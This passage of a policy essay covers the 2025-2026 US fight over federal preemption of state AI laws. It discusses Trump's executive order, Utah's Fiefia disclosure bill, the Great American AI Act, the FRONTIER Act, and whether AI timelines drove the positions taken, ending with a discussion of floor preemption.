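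President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

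The administration soon opposed a disclosure bill from its own party. The bill, by Republican Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required frontier AI developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. It also called for child-protection plans for large chatbots. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill without dissent. In February 2026, the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Utah Senate.

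The Great American AI Act, the June draft described earlier, came from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan in Congress. It paired a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development with federal requirements for published safety frameworks and outside audits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling preemption a "generational mistake". The industry group NetChoice supported the general effort but worried about the "aggressive auditing regime".

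The narrower FRONTIER Act followed in July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. But its own rules are stricter than SB 53's in important ways. It sets minimum standards for frameworks, requires annual audits, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Congress would replace the states as regulator, so supporters of this kind of preemption were not simply asking for less regulation.

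In the White House accord of September 29, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The outside auditor goes beyond Fiefia's disclosure bill, but the accord is voluntary, so no court can enforce it, and no state is in charge. The administration's position had probably changed after the summer's attacks, but its objections to Utah's bill seem to have been more about compulsion and state power than about the idea of checking AI companies.

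### Were timelines the real dispute?

The 99 to 1 vote could hardly reflect a shared forecast. The moratorium covered many kinds of state AI laws, so a senator could oppose it to protect children from chatbots without thinking about superintelligence. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. Fiefia, one of the signers, wants states to keep control over issues like deepfakes and fraud but would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

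The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act also differed over how urgent the danger was, but they supported the same bill. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Obernolte stresses American leadership and clear rules for companies, while Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, calls the situation "a four-alarm fire". None of the sponsors quoted there gives a date for powerful AI.

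People's views on competition with China don't divide neatly by timeline either. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that a patchwork of state laws would put the United States behind China. Short timelines strengthen this argument, as they strengthened Anthropic's case for dropping its promise to pause. But they also leave less time to prevent an accident, and the AI Futures Project concludes that the two countries need a deal.

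The patchwork of state laws is a real concern, but people who raise it often exaggerate it. Sacks cited 1,200 state AI bills, but according to Commonplace, states enacted 276 AI-related laws between 2023 and 2025, and only 33 of them regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. Where the three states' similar frontier laws set different deadlines for reporting incidents, a company can comply with all of them by meeting the shortest.

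Distrust of particular regulators explains some positions that timelines can't. The R Street Institute supports light regulation, but its *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026) urged companies to refuse preemption if getting it meant supporting online-safety laws the institute considered unconstitutional. EPIC opposed preemption by executive order because it doubted both the administration's authority and its commitment to protecting the public.

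Timelines should probably have mattered more than they did. If Congress had passed the three-year freeze in June 2026, it would have lasted until mid-2029, well past the date when Lifland and colleagues expect superhuman AI researchers. If timelines are long, states could wait out the freeze, though other harms might grow in the meantime. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Fiefia's objection that "Three years is a lifetime in AI".

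Trahan has since moved to *floor preemption*, under which a federal law overrides weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in force. She published an outline on November 19. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. It isn't clear which changes he objects to.

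A federal floor is safer than a ceiling if nobody knows how fast AI will improve, because a state could respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress. But a floor gives companies less of the uniformity they want, and someone has to decide which state laws are stricter than the federal one. If a state required reports within 24 hours but covered fewer kinds of incident than the federal law, a court might have to decide whether the state's rule was still valid.
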